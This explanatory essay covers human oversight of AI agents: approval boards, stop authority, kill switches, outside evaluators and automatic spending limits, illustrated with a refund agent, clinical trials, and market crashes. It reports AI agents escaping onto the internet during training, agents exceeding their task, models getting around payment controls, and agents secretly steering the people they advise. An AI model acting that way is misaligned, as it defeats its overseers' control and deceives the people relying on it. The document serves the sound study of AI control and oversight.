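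These rules do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) moved the starting date to 2 December 2027 for high-risk uses such as recruitment and credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices and lifts. A system already on the market by the relevant date is exempt unless its design changes significantly afterwards, though providers and users of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. Before lawmakers adopted the change, Laura Caroli, who helped negotiate the original Act, warned that a hiring system sold before December 2027 might stay outside it indefinitely (quoted in Soares, 2026, *EU's AI Act Delays Let High-Risk Systems Dodge Oversight*).

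The refund agent would probably never come under Article 14. Nannini and colleagues place customer service agents that process refunds under the Act's transparency rules, which require companies to tell people they are dealing with an AI system. Such an agent could become high-risk if a company also used it in credit or insurance decisions.

Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, find the provision on automation bias weak even where it applies. It obliges the provider to make awareness of the bias possible, but the bias occurs in the organisation that uses the system, where workload and management also contribute to it. They add that proving that the bias affected a particular decision would be hard, because often nobody knows what the unbiased decision would have been.

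### Who takes the blame

Requiring an overseer can also give an organisation someone to blame. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) compares such a person to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash, but here the human takes the damage and protects the technology's reputation. One of her cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, where operators shut off pumps that were cooling the reactor and newspapers blamed human error. But the control room had no direct display of the cooling water level, and managers had ignored recurring trouble with the filters. The operators did make the accident worse, partly because they had received false information from the plant.

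*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) applies Elish's idea to a reviewer who approves 300 of an agent's proposals a day, including some that wrongly freeze people's accounts. The reviewer has 96 seconds for each proposal in an eight-hour shift. Under EU data protection law, the organisation remains accountable for the frozen accounts, and the reviewer's approvals are evidence that the organisation designed its oversight badly. The retailer's 40 clerks would be in much the same position, with 240 refunds each per shift.

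An organisation should match responsibility to control. It shouldn't hold a clerk responsible for an error that the clerk lacked the time, information or authority to catch. If it can't give the clerk these, the person who decided to run the agent that way should answer for the result.

### Is approval the wrong control?

Some critics don't want human approval to be the normal safeguard. Matt Palmer, in *The red flag for AI?*, compares it to Britain's Locomotives Act of 1865, which required a man with a red flag to walk 60 yards ahead of each self-propelled vehicle, so cars could go no faster than he did. Palmer thinks companies will lose the benefits of AI if a person has to check every decision. He prefers testing before deployment, live monitoring, and circuit breakers that halt a misbehaving system. O'Reilly's article adds that when every step needs approval, teams quietly bypass the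 controls to keep their systems running. Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) argues that such policies do harm because they create a false sense of security and make vendors and policymakers less accountable.

Requiring approval lets a person stop a harmful action before it happens. A circuit breaker acts once something has started to go wrong, which is early enough for a run of bad refunds but too late for a leaked customer list. The person approving might also notice a harm that nobody wrote a rule for, such as a string of refunds to one employee's bank card. And people have a claim to be heard before a decision hurts them. In a 2025 resolution quoted by Palmer, the Global Privacy Assembly said that oversight is unlikely to be meaningful if people can object only after they have felt the effects.

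These are good reasons to have a person review a decision, but a signature doesn't prove that anyone did. Stanford Law School's *AI and the Accountability Lag* cites reports that doctors at the US health insurer Cigna denied claims in batches, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. At that speed, one person could sign off on all 1,200 of the retailer's hourly refunds in 24 minutes, the time it takes to check the largest 12 properly.

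The two sides disagree less than the red flag suggests. Palmer would keep human review for the small class of decisions that seriously affect an individual, and O'Reilly's article supports it for irreversible ones. The two sides mainly disagree about the default, and the evidence on that question favours the critics, because having a person approve every decision is expensive and catches few problems. Irreversible and life-changing decisions should still wait for a person, but that person may miss the problem, so an organisation shouldn't rely on approval alone to prevent a disaster.

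### Reserved decisions

For the most serious matters, an organisation can go further and reserve the decision for a person. The agent has no credentials to carry out a reserved decision, so it doesn't submit a request for someone to click through. A person has to start the action and do the work, which makes a reflexive "yes" much less likely.

Claude Code's auto mode does something similar. Its automated check is designed never to approve sending a user's code or passwords to an outside destination. Users who want to send them must leave auto mode or run the command themselves.

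The retailer might reserve five decisions for staff: changing the returns policy, widening the agent's permissions, deleting payment records, exporting customer data, and restarting the agent after a serious fault. The list should stay short, because staff who had to make reserved decisions fifty times a day would soon write a script to make them.

Each reserved decision needs an owner. Rosenbacke and colleagues want this to be an identifiable person rather than a committee. They also want a record, made before the action, of who supplied the evidence, who objected and what they said. Later reviews would judge the decision by what the owner knew at the time, so a reasonable choice that turned out badly would be defensible. This gives the owner some protection from being blamed for failures they had little control over.

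### The agent register

An organisation needs to know which agents it runs before it can sort their actions. An agent register lists every agent with a named owner, a purpose, the minimum permissions for that purpose and an expiry date. The entry for the refund agent might name the head of customer payments as its owner and give its purpose as refunding returned goods under the published policy. It might permit the agent to read orders and send refunds to the card used for the purchase, and expire on 31 March 2027.

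The owner should be someone who can change the agent's permissions or switch it off. Naming a junior clerk who can do neither would only establish whom to blame if something goes wrong.

An agent's stated purpose matters because, as *Let the Agent Do It?* notes, an agent can stay within its permissions and still exceed its task. A refund agent, for example, might start paying unhappy customers who had returned nothing. Its permissions would allow that, but anyone comparing the payments with the stated purpose could see the problem.

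To set the permissions, the organisation has to know what the agent interacts with. Nannini and colleagues consider this the basic task for companies that provide agents, and recommend a full inventory of each agent's external actions, data flows and connected systems, and of the people it affects. They also want software outside the model to enforce the permissions. For the refund agent, the payment system itself would reject a refund to any card other than the original one.

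The expiry date is meant for agents that people have forgotten. Rosenbacke and colleagues warn that an agent can keep carrying out an instruction long after the person who gave it has moved on. If the agent's credentials lapse on the expiry date, it stops even if no one remembers to shut it down.

Reviewers can also start approving renewals without thinking. A company with 300 registered agents and 90-day expiry dates would review about three renewals a day, which is manageable. On the same schedule, Anthropic's roughly 30,000 agents would require about 333 decisions a day if each were renewed separately, more than the overloaded reviewer's 300. A company with that many agents should register each role, such as "refund agent", with one entry covering every copy that does the same job with the same permissions.

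## Giving a review board power between meetings

A board that meets every four weeks can govern an agent between meetings only through decisions it has already made. It approves a range of behaviour for the agent, sets the conditions under which the agent must stop, and gives someone on duty the power to stop it. This power, called stop authority, differs from the power to advise or warn because the person who holds it can stop the agent without anyone else's agreement.

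The retailer's board might allow its refund agent to pay up to 20 refunds a minute, each to the card used for the purchase. A clerk already checks 12 ordinary refunds an hour, picked at random. The board could tell the duty manager to stop the agent as soon as the clerk finds two wrong refunds in a day. If one refund in 10,000 is normally wrong, the clerk would find two in a day by chance about once in seven years. If a fault made one in 20 wrong, the clerk would find the second error after three hours and twenty minutes on average. The retailer would have lost $12,000 by then, which is within the $20,000 the board can tolerate. But a clerk who recognised only half the errors would take twice as long, and the loss would reach $24,000.

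Someone with the authority to order a stop has to be awake on every shift, and must not fear the consequences of a false alarm. Rosenbacke and colleagues point to the andon cord in Toyota's factories, which any worker can pull to stop the whole production line without being punished. The retailer reserves the decision to restart for someone more senior, because a mistaken restart brings the fault back, while a mistaken stop delays some refunds.

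### Stopping rules in clinical trials

Medical researchers have worked this way for decades. In many large drug trials, neither the patients nor their doctors know who is taking the drug and who is taking a placebo. A data monitoring committee of independent doctors and statisticians sees the results for each group while the trial runs. It can recommend ending the trial early if the drug turns out to be harmful, or so effective that withholding it would be wrong.

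The committee can't recommend stopping the trial the first time a result looks statistically significant. If a drug does nothing, a single look at the data with the usual 5% threshold has a 5% chance of suggesting an effect. With five looks, the chance rises to about 14%. Before the trial starts, statisticians therefore set a stricter threshold for each look. A common choice is the O'Brien–Fleming boundary, which requires very strong evidence early on and close to the usual amount at the end.

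For example, suppose a trial has two equal groups and ends after 400 deaths, and the committee looks at the data after every 80 deaths. The p-value in the table is the probability of a difference at least that large if the drug has no effect.

| Deaths so far | p-value required | Smallest imbalance that crosses the boundary |
|---|---|---|
| 80 | 0.000005 | 61 against 19 |
| 160 | 0.0013 | 101 against 59 |
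| 240 | 0.008 | 141 against 99 |
| 320 | 0.023 | 181 against 139 |
| 400 | 0.041 | 221 against 179 |

The gap is 42 deaths in every row, so applying the rule only requires subtraction. Over all five looks, a useless drug has about a 5% chance of crossing the boundary.

Committees often accept weaker evidence of harm than of benefit. In the 1980s, many doctors prescribed encainide and flecainide to people with irregular heartbeats after a heart attack, expecting the drugs to prevent sudden death. Researchers in the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial took patients off both drugs in 1989. In the published results, 63 patients taking the drugs had died, compared with 26 in a placebo group of similar size.

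The committee reviews a trial after a set number of deaths, so a trial in which people die faster is reviewed sooner. An AI developer could similarly have a board review an agent after every 100,000 tasks, however few days they took. The board could also delegate as trials do. A doctor who thinks the drug is hurting a patient can take that patient off it without waiting for the committee.

The committee can usually only recommend. The sponsor, often the company that makes the drug, decides, though it would struggle to justify to regulators why it ignored a warning. Trials also have an outcome that is easy to count, whereas an agent's worst failures may be hidden or happen only once. For harms such as break-ins at other companies, the boundary should be a single incident, because no sensible board would wait for a statistically significant number.

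### Approved changes to medical software

A stopping rule doesn't help a board with an agent that keeps changing. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) faced this problem with medical software, because manufacturers generally had to apply again to make a significant change to an authorised product. In December 2022, Congress gave the FDA explicit power to approve a "predetermined change control plan" along with the product.

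Under the FDA's guidance for AI-enabled devices, the manufacturer submits a plan that describes the changes it intends to make, explains how it will develop and test them, and assesses their benefits and risks. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application, as long as it follows the plan's procedure. It can't release a version that fails the tests, and it has to go back to the FDA for any significant change outside the plan.

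Suppose a program looks for signs of stroke in brain scans. Its plan might let the manufacturer retrain it for new brands of scanner, as long as each version finds at least 95% of the strokes in a separate set of test scans and raises no more false alarms than the previous one. Retraining it to look for tumours would need a new application.

The retailer's board could approve a similar plan for replacing the model behind its refund agent. A new version might have to decide 1,990 of 2,000 old cases correctly, including known frauds, and keep the same permissions. Staff would keep the old version ready in case they had to switch back. The board would then spend its meetings on changes that widened what the agent could do.

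The comparison is weaker for general-purpose models. A stroke detector does one job, and its makers can measure how well it performs. A new general-purpose model might pass all the refund tests and also be much better at getting around the payment system's controls, which those tests wouldn't reveal. A developer also can't wait for a big training run to prompt a review. OpenAI said in April 2025 that advances in reasoning let it improve models more often, sometimes without a major new run. A plan for agents should therefore require the board to review any version with markedly greater general abilities, even if it passes every test.

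### Reviewing weapons before anyone uses them

Some systems act too fast for any review during use. A ship's defences may have only seconds to shoot down a missile, so lawyers and senior officials have to review the system before the navy installs it. Article 36 of the 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires states that study, develop, acquire or adopt a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. The United States has not ratified the protocol but carries out its own legal reviews.

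The US Department of Defense added a senior review for autonomous weapons in Directive 3000.09. Under the 2023 version, three top officials must approve such a weapon before formal development and again before the armed forces field it. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part both times, joined by the under secretary for research at the first review and the under secretary for acquisition at the second. Some weapons are exempt, including supervised systems that defend ships and bases against sudden attacks, though they still need a legal review. The deputy secretary can waive the senior review when the military need is urgent.

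The officials approve a weapon for limited use. The directive requires the weapon to complete an attack within the time, area and other limits its commander intended. If it can't, it must break off or ask its operator for further instructions. One weakness of these reviews is that the state that wants the weapon also judges it, and Article 36 does not require the state to publish the result.

The duty manager would also be too late to stop an agent that could leak a customer list in a second, so the board has to decide beforehand which systems the agent may reach and for how long. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes a safety review before a model moves from isolated research to use by staff, and another before public release. *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) reports that OpenAI requires an approved safety case for every research job that runs agents. A safety case is a structured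 argument, backed by evidence, that a system's risks are acceptable. The aviation and nuclear industries use them, but OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* acknowledges that making them as rigorous for AI will be hard, because new abilities emerge as models improve.

### Who can stop an AI system now

At the leading AI companies, senior staff can halt a training run or refuse a release. Pistillo and colleagues list chief executives, chief scientists, safety and security committees, and "Responsible Scaling Officers", the title Anthropic gives the executive in charge of its safety policy. They add that Anthropic is considering which decisions to keep for people as agents take over more of its research, but has not yet named any.

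OpenAI has a board-like body called the Safety Advisory Group, made up of leaders from across the company. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the group recommends what safeguards a model needs, and OpenAI's leadership makes the final decision. A committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board can oversee these decisions. Under the framework, the advisory group can warn but has no authority to order a stop.

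OpenAI's managers have used their power to stop training. In August 2026 they announced a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error, on the latest models intended for release. After an agent reached the internet in September, OpenAI stopped training and testing its most capable models for 11 days. Rosenbacke and colleagues regard a power to stop that nobody has used or tested as only a claim, and by that standard OpenAI's internal power is real. But the people who stopped the training had also started it, so the pauses don't show what would happen if the advisory group wanted to stop and the leadership didn't.

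Rosenbacke and colleagues found no laboratory that had described who outside the company has the power to stop anything. Some US bills would give the government that power.

### OpenAI's 30-minute rule

A person on duty with authority to stop an agent still has to decide what to do when the evidence is unclear. In June 2026, OpenAI's on-call staff let a suspicious run continue, and the company has since told its responders what to do when in doubt.

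OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a procedure in which simple detectors continuously monitor the model's internal activity and pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators. If they find that an agent has probably crossed a critical security boundary, the system pages the safety, security and research teams. The teams are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. This monitoring covers all reinforcement learning and evaluations in which models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools. For the more capable Astra models, it covers all tool use. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing cost of the work it covers.

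The rule reverses the burden of proof. Under it, the on-call team in June would have had to show that nothing was wrong before letting the run continue.

A rough calculation shows why this makes sense for severe alarms. If stopping the refund agent for an hour costs the retailer $2,000 in overtime and lost goodwill, and an hour of paying only wrong refunds costs $72,000, then stopping is worthwhile when the chance that the alarm is real exceeds one in 36. The duty manager should therefore leave the agent running only if she is at least 97% sure that the alarm is false. The rule would be a bad one for the retailer's routine alerts, because only about one in a hundred finds a real error. The time limit also has to suit the harm. Thirty minutes of wrong refunds would cost the retailer $36,000, so its own limit should be nearer ten minutes.

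When OpenAI replayed the records of the Hugging Face incident through its expanded monitoring, the system alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents escaped, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. If the team had then followed the 30-minute rule, the agents would have been outside for about an hour.

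The September incident was a harder test because staff weren't expecting it. OpenAI had published the rule a month earlier. If the alert belonged to the most severe class, responders should have paused the run within 30 minutes unless they had ruled out a problem. The run continued for two and a half hours. A written rule evidently doesn't guarantee that the people on duty will follow it.

In November, OpenAI introduced a central system for stopping research jobs. OpenAI's *Control Room* gives a maximum delay of 35 seconds between the decision to stop a job and the end of the model's output. Each job has an identity number, and the servers that run the models reject requests from a job once someone has cancelled its number, so the stop works even if the job's own code ignores it. Raj adds that the servers reject every request if Control Room itself fails. The 35 seconds start only when a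 person or monitoring system decides to stop the job. CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* notes that OpenAI has not said how often it has used the system or how many of those stops were false alarms.

### The evidence against approval boards

The best-known evidence against review boards comes from ordinary software development. DORA, a research programme that studies how organisations build and run software, has surveyed tens of thousands of people in the industry. In *Accelerate* (2018), Forsgren, Humble and Kim reported that teams that needed approval from a manager or board outside the team released software less often and took longer to deliver changes and recover from failures. Their changes failed about as often as other teams' changes. The book concludes that outside approval is worse than no approval process at all. Teams whose members reviewed one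 another's changes did better. DORA's 2019 report again found no sign that a more formal approval process led to fewer failures.

This result is unsurprising. Board members outside the team judge a summary of code they have never worked on. When approval is slow, teams also tend to save up small changes and release them together, which makes a fault harder to find. However, the evidence is survey answers, and frequent failures may be partly a cause of having a board rather than an effect, since a company whose systems keep breaking is more likely to set one up.

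DORA counts a change as a failure if it degrades a service and needs a quick repair. Such failures are common and usually reversible, so the finding applies well to routine changes to an agent, such as rewording its instructions. It is much weaker evidence about rare disasters. If 10% of changes fail and a board halves that rate, researchers need about 430 changes with a board and 430 without to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If one change in 100,000 causes a disaster and a board halves that rate, they need nearly five million of each, so a survey of ordinary failures could easily miss the board's effect on disasters.

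That doesn't show that boards prevent disasters. A board that can't spot ordinary faults in a summary will probably miss subtler ones. The evidence supports taking routine changes away from boards, as change control plans do, and using the time saved to examine a few dangerous decisions properly.

Even then, a board may approve whatever it receives. Pistillo and colleagues cite a trial in which AI agents were secretly assigned an option to favour, and the people they advised chose it 86% of the time. An AI company whose agents write the board's briefing papers runs the same risk. The board could ask someone whose pay and promotion don't depend on the project to argue against each proposal. Rosenbacke and colleagues consider the number of decisions that changed after a challenge more informative than the number of stops. A board that has approved 200 proposals without changing any should test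 whether it would catch a bad one, for instance by having someone slip in a flawed proposal, because the 200 may not all have been good.

### What outside evaluators may do

A company's employees depend on its management for their jobs. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) covers a Financial Times report that in July OpenAI disbanded the team that assessed catastrophic risks. OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains. Either way, the managers whose plans such a team assesses also decide its future.

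Outside evaluators are meant to be more independent. In September 2026, Anthropic promised to let some work inside the company with the same access as employees, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made the same promise. On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that they can get access to unreleased models, source code, training data and monitoring systems, and can talk to researchers. The terms vary, as described by thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*:

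| Evaluator | What it examines | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Six people for four months, with two public reports |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Sets its own priorities within that run; a second study awaits agreement |
| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks; may not publish results about internal-only models |
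| Goodfire | The inner workings of models during training | Reports mainly to OpenAI's researchers, with some public findings |

The evaluators can't use OpenAI's Slack, and the company limits whom they can talk to. None of the four projects checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules. thezvi welcomes the agreements but, for these reasons, thinks they fall well short of Altman's promise. Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently fired agree, though they have their own dispute with the company.

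Apollo's terms give it some protection. OpenAI can ask it to remove confidential information, including evidence for Apollo's conclusions, but not just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can use what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so publicly, which can embarrass the company but doesn't let Apollo stop anything.

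Earlier reviews show how much a company can control through access. When METR (2025) reviewed OpenAI's tests of an open model, gpt-oss-120b, a nondisclosure agreement required it to get OpenAI's approval before publishing. For the Hugging Face investigation, METR and Redwood Research had six days on OpenAI's premises. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) states that, except where it notes otherwise, OpenAI removed nothing important to its conclusions. But METR also records that OpenAI set the period under investigation, which began on 26 June and so left out May, when OpenAI staff first saw the agents' messages. Pistillo and colleagues report that in METR's later study of AI research at Anthropic, most of the decisive evidence was blacked out. A planned check of how much computing power the company devoted to safety was also dropped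 partway through. Pistillo and colleagues work for Apollo, which would benefit from better access, but METR's experience supports their complaint.

### Powers that nobody uses

Anthropic has compared its embedded evaluators to bank supervisors. Rosenbacke and colleagues reply that bank supervisors have three advantages the evaluators lack. A bank can't choose to cut off its supervisors' pay. The supervisors have a known series of steps, from a question to a warning to an order. They can also act, for instance by freezing a product or blocking a dividend.

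Rosenbacke and colleagues would pay AI supervisors from a fund to which all the laboratories contribute. The supervisor could stop a short list of actions, such as starting a training run above a certain size or letting agents operate outside an isolated environment, and would not report to the chief executive. Laboratories could set this up by contract without waiting for a law. As a precedent, before the United States had a central bank, the New York clearing house, set up by banks, examined its members and suspended those that failed. However, a laboratory that signed such a contract alone could fall behind its rivals, so Rosenbacke and colleagues expect that a lasting arrangement will need legislation.

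Even a supervisor with legal powers can fail. FINMA, the Swiss financial regulator, carried out 108 on-site reviews at Credit Suisse between 2018 and 2022. According to its report on the bank's collapse, it found 382 problems that needed action and rated 113 high or critical risks. It had also completed eleven enforcement proceedings against the bank since 2012. Yet it never used its strongest power, and in March 2023 the Swiss authorities had to arrange a takeover by UBS over a weekend. FINMA later asked for more powers, including the power to impose fines.

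Withdrawing the licence of such a large bank would probably have set off the crisis that FINMA wanted to prevent. A company that depends on an agent could also find it hard to shut the agent down, even if it has no other way to intervene. If the retailer's duty manager has no option in the week after Christmas except shutting down all refunds, she may wait too long for proof. The board should also give her smaller steps, such as cutting the agent from 20 refunds a minute to two, or switching back to the previous version. It should decide in advance how long she can give each step to work before she must shut the agent down.

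## Setting limits that stop an agent automatically

A duty manager can slow or stop an agent only if she notices the problem. An automatic limit is a rule that people set in advance and software enforces, so it works even when nobody is watching. The retailer's board might spend a month studying old payment records and decide that refunds, which usually total $12,000 in ten minutes, shouldn't exceed $18,000. The payment system then adds up the refunds and stops the agent if the total passes the limit.

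People should choose the limit, because this means weighing annoyed customers against possible losses, and the software will enforce a bad limit as quickly as a good one.

### Four kinds of limit

| Kind of limit | Example for the refund agent | What it prevents | What it costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spending and rate caps | At most $400 per refund and 30 refunds a minute | One huge payment, or a flood of small ones | Some honest customers wait for a clerk |
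| Narrow, expiring permissions | Access to one customer's order for ten minutes | Misuse of other customers' records, or of a stolen password the next day | Work stalls when the agent needs something staff didn't foresee |
| Delays on irreversible actions | Money leaves the account two hours after the agent orders a payment | Losses from faults that staff discover within two hours | Urgent payments wait too |
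| Automatic pauses | All refunds stop above $18,000 in ten minutes | A surge that continues while staff look for the cause | Correct refunds stop as well |

A cap slows the losses from a faulty agent but doesn't stop them. If every refund is wrong, a retailer whose agent is capped at 30 refunds a minute can still lose $1,800 a minute. Pausing the agent stops the loss but also delays every honest customer, so the retailer needs to keep caps on at all times and pause the agent only rarely.

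Delaying an agent's actions can cause little inconvenience. Customers often wait days for a refund to reach their card, so few would notice another two hours. Suppose a fault made every refund wrong and the response took 168 minutes, as it did at OpenAI in September. Staff could cancel every payment from the last two hours, and the retailer would lose only the first 48 minutes' worth, or $57,600 instead of $201,600. The delay would help only if someone discovered the fault in time, so the retailer would still need a monitor or a clerk checking samples.

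Narrow permissions have a different advantage, because they don't require anyone to guess a threshold.

### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

Financial markets have the longest experience with automatic limits, because trading software outpaced human traders long before AI agents existed. On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, a mutual fund company set out to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts worth about $4.1 billion. E-minis are futures that track the S&P 500, an index of large US companies. Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues quote the official account of what followed in *The Flash Crash*.

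The company's selling program started at 2:32 p.m. New York time. It was set to sell at a rate of 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. By 2:45 it had sold about 35,000 contracts, and the remaining buy orders covered fewer than 1,050, under 1% of the level at the start of the day.

At 2:45:28 the Chicago Mercantile Exchange's software paused E-mini trading for five seconds. It does this when waiting orders would otherwise push the price outside a set range, which was six index points either way for the E-mini. During the pause, traders could place, change or cancel orders, but no trades took place. The exchange then reopened with an auction, as it does every morning. Prices steadied and soon began to rise, and by 3:08 the E-mini was almost back to its earlier level.

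CME Group (2010), which owns the exchange, said the five-second pause let traders supply the missing orders and ultimately led to the rally. The company had an interest in saying so, but the US futures and stock market regulators, the CFTC and SEC, reached a similar view in *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010). One event can't prove that the pause caused the rally, since prices might have recovered anyway. FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash* reports that the regulators' advisory committee thought five seconds had worked well that day but might be too short after major news.

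The pause also covered only one market. Between 2:40 and 3:00, over 20,000 trades in more than 300 shares and funds went through at prices at least 60% away from those at 2:40. Many trading firms had automatic pauses too, and the regulators' report warns that a market can run out of buyers when many participants withdraw at once. A pause that protects one company can therefore hurt others that depend on that company. If hundreds of companies used the same AI model with the same pause triggers, their agents might all stop at about the same time.

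The selling program could sell only 9% of the recent trading volume, but volume soared as prices fell, so its limit rose during the panic. The retailer would make the same mistake if it capped refunds at a percentage of the day's orders instead of a safer fixed sum, because fraudsters could raise the cap by placing thousands of orders.

### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Knight Capital, a broker that handled about a tenth of US share trading, had a fixed limit but no software to enforce it, according to *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), a settlement order from the SEC, the US stock market regulator.

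In July 2012 Knight installed new code on the servers that sent its orders to the exchanges, but a technician updated only seven of the eight. The eighth still contained a function Knight had stopped using in 2003. On 1 August the new type of order switched on the old function, which kept sending orders after the customers' requests had been filled. Knight made 4 million trades from 212 customer orders in about 45 minutes. It lost more than $460 million, or roughly $10 million a minute.

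The unwanted shares piled up in an account with a $2 million limit. They came to about $6.65 billion, counting both the shares Knight had bought and those it had sold without owning. If the total had grown at a steady pace, the account would have passed its limit in about a second. Senior staff saw the position growing, but their monitoring screen didn't show the limits, ran late when trading was heavy, and couldn't stop an order.

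Knight's staff had no written guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system, and they tried to repair this one while it was still trading. They removed the new code from the seven servers that were working properly, which switched on the old function there too. Even OpenAI's 30-minute rule would have been far too slow, since Knight lost about $300 million in half an hour.

The SEC already had a rule against this kind of accident. Rule 15c3-5, which it adopted in November 2010, requires brokers to check orders before they reach the market. Their controls have to block orders that:

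- would take a customer or the broker past a preset credit or capital limit
- have a price or size that looks wrong
- appear to be duplicates

Brokers must also review these controls at least once a year, and the chief executive must certify that they comply.

Knight had reviewed its controls and concluded that it complied with the rule. But the review mostly listed the existing controls and confirmed that they worked, and did not consider what would happen if the order system went wrong. Knight paid a $12 million penalty in what the SEC called its first case under the rule.

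The SEC pointed out that Knight could have compared the orders leaving its system with those coming in. The retailer could similarly compare refunds with the parcels that arrive at its warehouse.

### Do trading halts calm markets?

After the flash crash, US regulators introduced automatic pauses for individual shares and later revised the older rules for halting the whole market. For most of the trading day, a large company's shares now can't trade more than 5% above or below their average price over the previous five minutes. If the price stays at the edge of that band for 15 seconds, trading in the share pauses for five minutes. The bands are wider for smaller companies and very cheap shares.

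The thresholds for the whole market depend on how far the S&P 500 has fallen since the previous day's close:

| Fall | What happens |
|---|---|
| 7% | Trading stops for 15 minutes, unless it is 3:25 p.m. or later |
| 13% | The same again |
| 20% | Trading stops for the rest of the day |

The 7% rule stopped trading four times in March 2020, as the pandemic spread.

Supporters argue that halts give traders time to take in news and find the money to buy. Critics describe a "magnet effect", in which traders who fear being locked in sell before the halt and push the price towards the level that triggers it. Halts happen only on turbulent days, so researchers can't measure their effect simply by comparing those days with calm ones.

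*How Effective are Trading Pauses?* (Hautsch and Horvath, 2017) dealt with this by comparing 1,513 pauses on the Nasdaq exchange with similar price swings in the same shares before the rule existed. The pauses tended to break the price trend. Some traders began to buy falling shares before the pause, apparently because they knew it would protect them if the fall continued. But prices also became more volatile and trading more expensive, both before the pause and for up to half an hour afterwards. Hautsch and Horvath also cite Brogaard and Roshak, who found that pauses made extreme price movements smaller but left prices slow to reflect news.

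*The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov and colleagues, 2024) compared a mathematical model of a market with and without a halt rule. With the rule, volatility rose sharply near the threshold for a halt, which made a halt more likely. The market data examined in the paper fitted the model.

China's experience seems to support them. In January 2016 it introduced a rule that halted trading for 15 minutes after a 5% fall and for the rest of the day after a 7% fall. On 4 and 7 January the market hit the first threshold, reopened, and reached the second within minutes. Regulators suspended the rule after four days. *Unintended consequences of market-wide circuit breakers in China* concludes that the halts failed to stabilise the market and delayed price adjustment. The narrow gap between the thresholds probably contributed, since traders who came back after the first halt knew that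 a further two-point fall would stop them selling until the next day.

Other Chinese evidence suggests the opposite. Shares there also have daily price limits, and *The cooling-off effect of price limits in the Chinese stock markets* (2018) found that from 2000 to 2011 trading tended to calm down as prices approached those limits, especially when prices were falling. But *The magnet effect of circuit breakers and its interactions with price limits* (2020) studied a small group of shares that hit their upper limits during a market collapse. On one measure, the pull towards those limits was six times as strong when the index was within 3% of a market-wide halt.

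Halts seem able to interrupt a runaway price, but they often make trading rougher near the threshold. *Price Dynamics with Circuit Breakers*, a theoretical paper, predicts a weaker magnet effect if the halt depends on volatility instead of a particular price.

The magnet effect occurs only when people know the threshold and lose out by acting late. Customers who heard that refunds were about to pause might rush to claim them, so the retailer shouldn't publish its limit. An agent with a target to meet might also hurry to finish before a daily cap stops it. The retailer can check whether the agent's behaviour changes as it nears the cap.

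### Missed faults and false alarms

A lower limit catches smaller faults but stops the agent more often when nothing is wrong. Suppose the payment system totals the refunds every ten minutes, or 144 times a day, and that ordinary totals follow a bell curve with an average of $12,000 and a standard deviation (typical spread) of $2,000. The $18,000 limit is then three standard deviations above the average, and an ordinary busy spell would exceed it about once every five days.

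If a fault doubled every refund, the first full ten-minute total would be about $24,000. The system would almost certainly stop the agent then, after $12,000 of overpayments. A fault that raised every refund by 25% would be much harder to catch, because the average total would be $15,000 and the system would stop the agent only during a busy period.

The table compares three limits for this smaller fault, which costs $300 a minute. It assumes each false alarm stops refunds for 15 minutes and costs $500. The last column adds the cost of a year's false alarms to the loss from one such fault.

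| Limit | False alarms | Average time to catch the fault | Loss by then | Yearly cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $16,000 | 3 a day | 32 minutes | $10,000 | $610,000 |
| $18,000 | 1 every 5 days | 2.5 hours | $45,000 | $80,000 |
| $20,000 | 1 every 7 months | 27 hours | $480,000 | $480,000 |

The $18,000 limit is easily the cheapest of the three, but its average loss is more than twice the $20,000 the board can tolerate from one fault. A second limit over a longer period would help, because random variation partly cancels out over time while losses from the fault keep adding up. With an hourly limit of $87,000, compared with the usual $72,000, the system would have about a 73% chance of catching the fault in its first full hour, after a loss of $18,000. This would add a false alarm about every five weeks, or more often in practice, because busy spells tend to last longer than ten minutes.

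US stock exchanges have faced the same trade-off. At first, trading in a share paused when its price moved 10% from its highest or lowest point in the previous five minutes. In 2013 the exchanges began to replace this rule with the 5% band around the average. Hautsch and Horvath found that, among Nasdaq shares that paused at all, the average number of pauses rose from 0.57 to 4.60 a year.

None of these totals would reveal a fault that paid the usual $12,000 to the wrong people, so the retailer also needs to check where the money goes. The payment system already rejects refunds to any card other than the one used for the purchase. It could also hold each refund until the matching parcel reaches the warehouse, though customers would then wait longer for their money. It could flag any customer who receives more than three refunds in a month.

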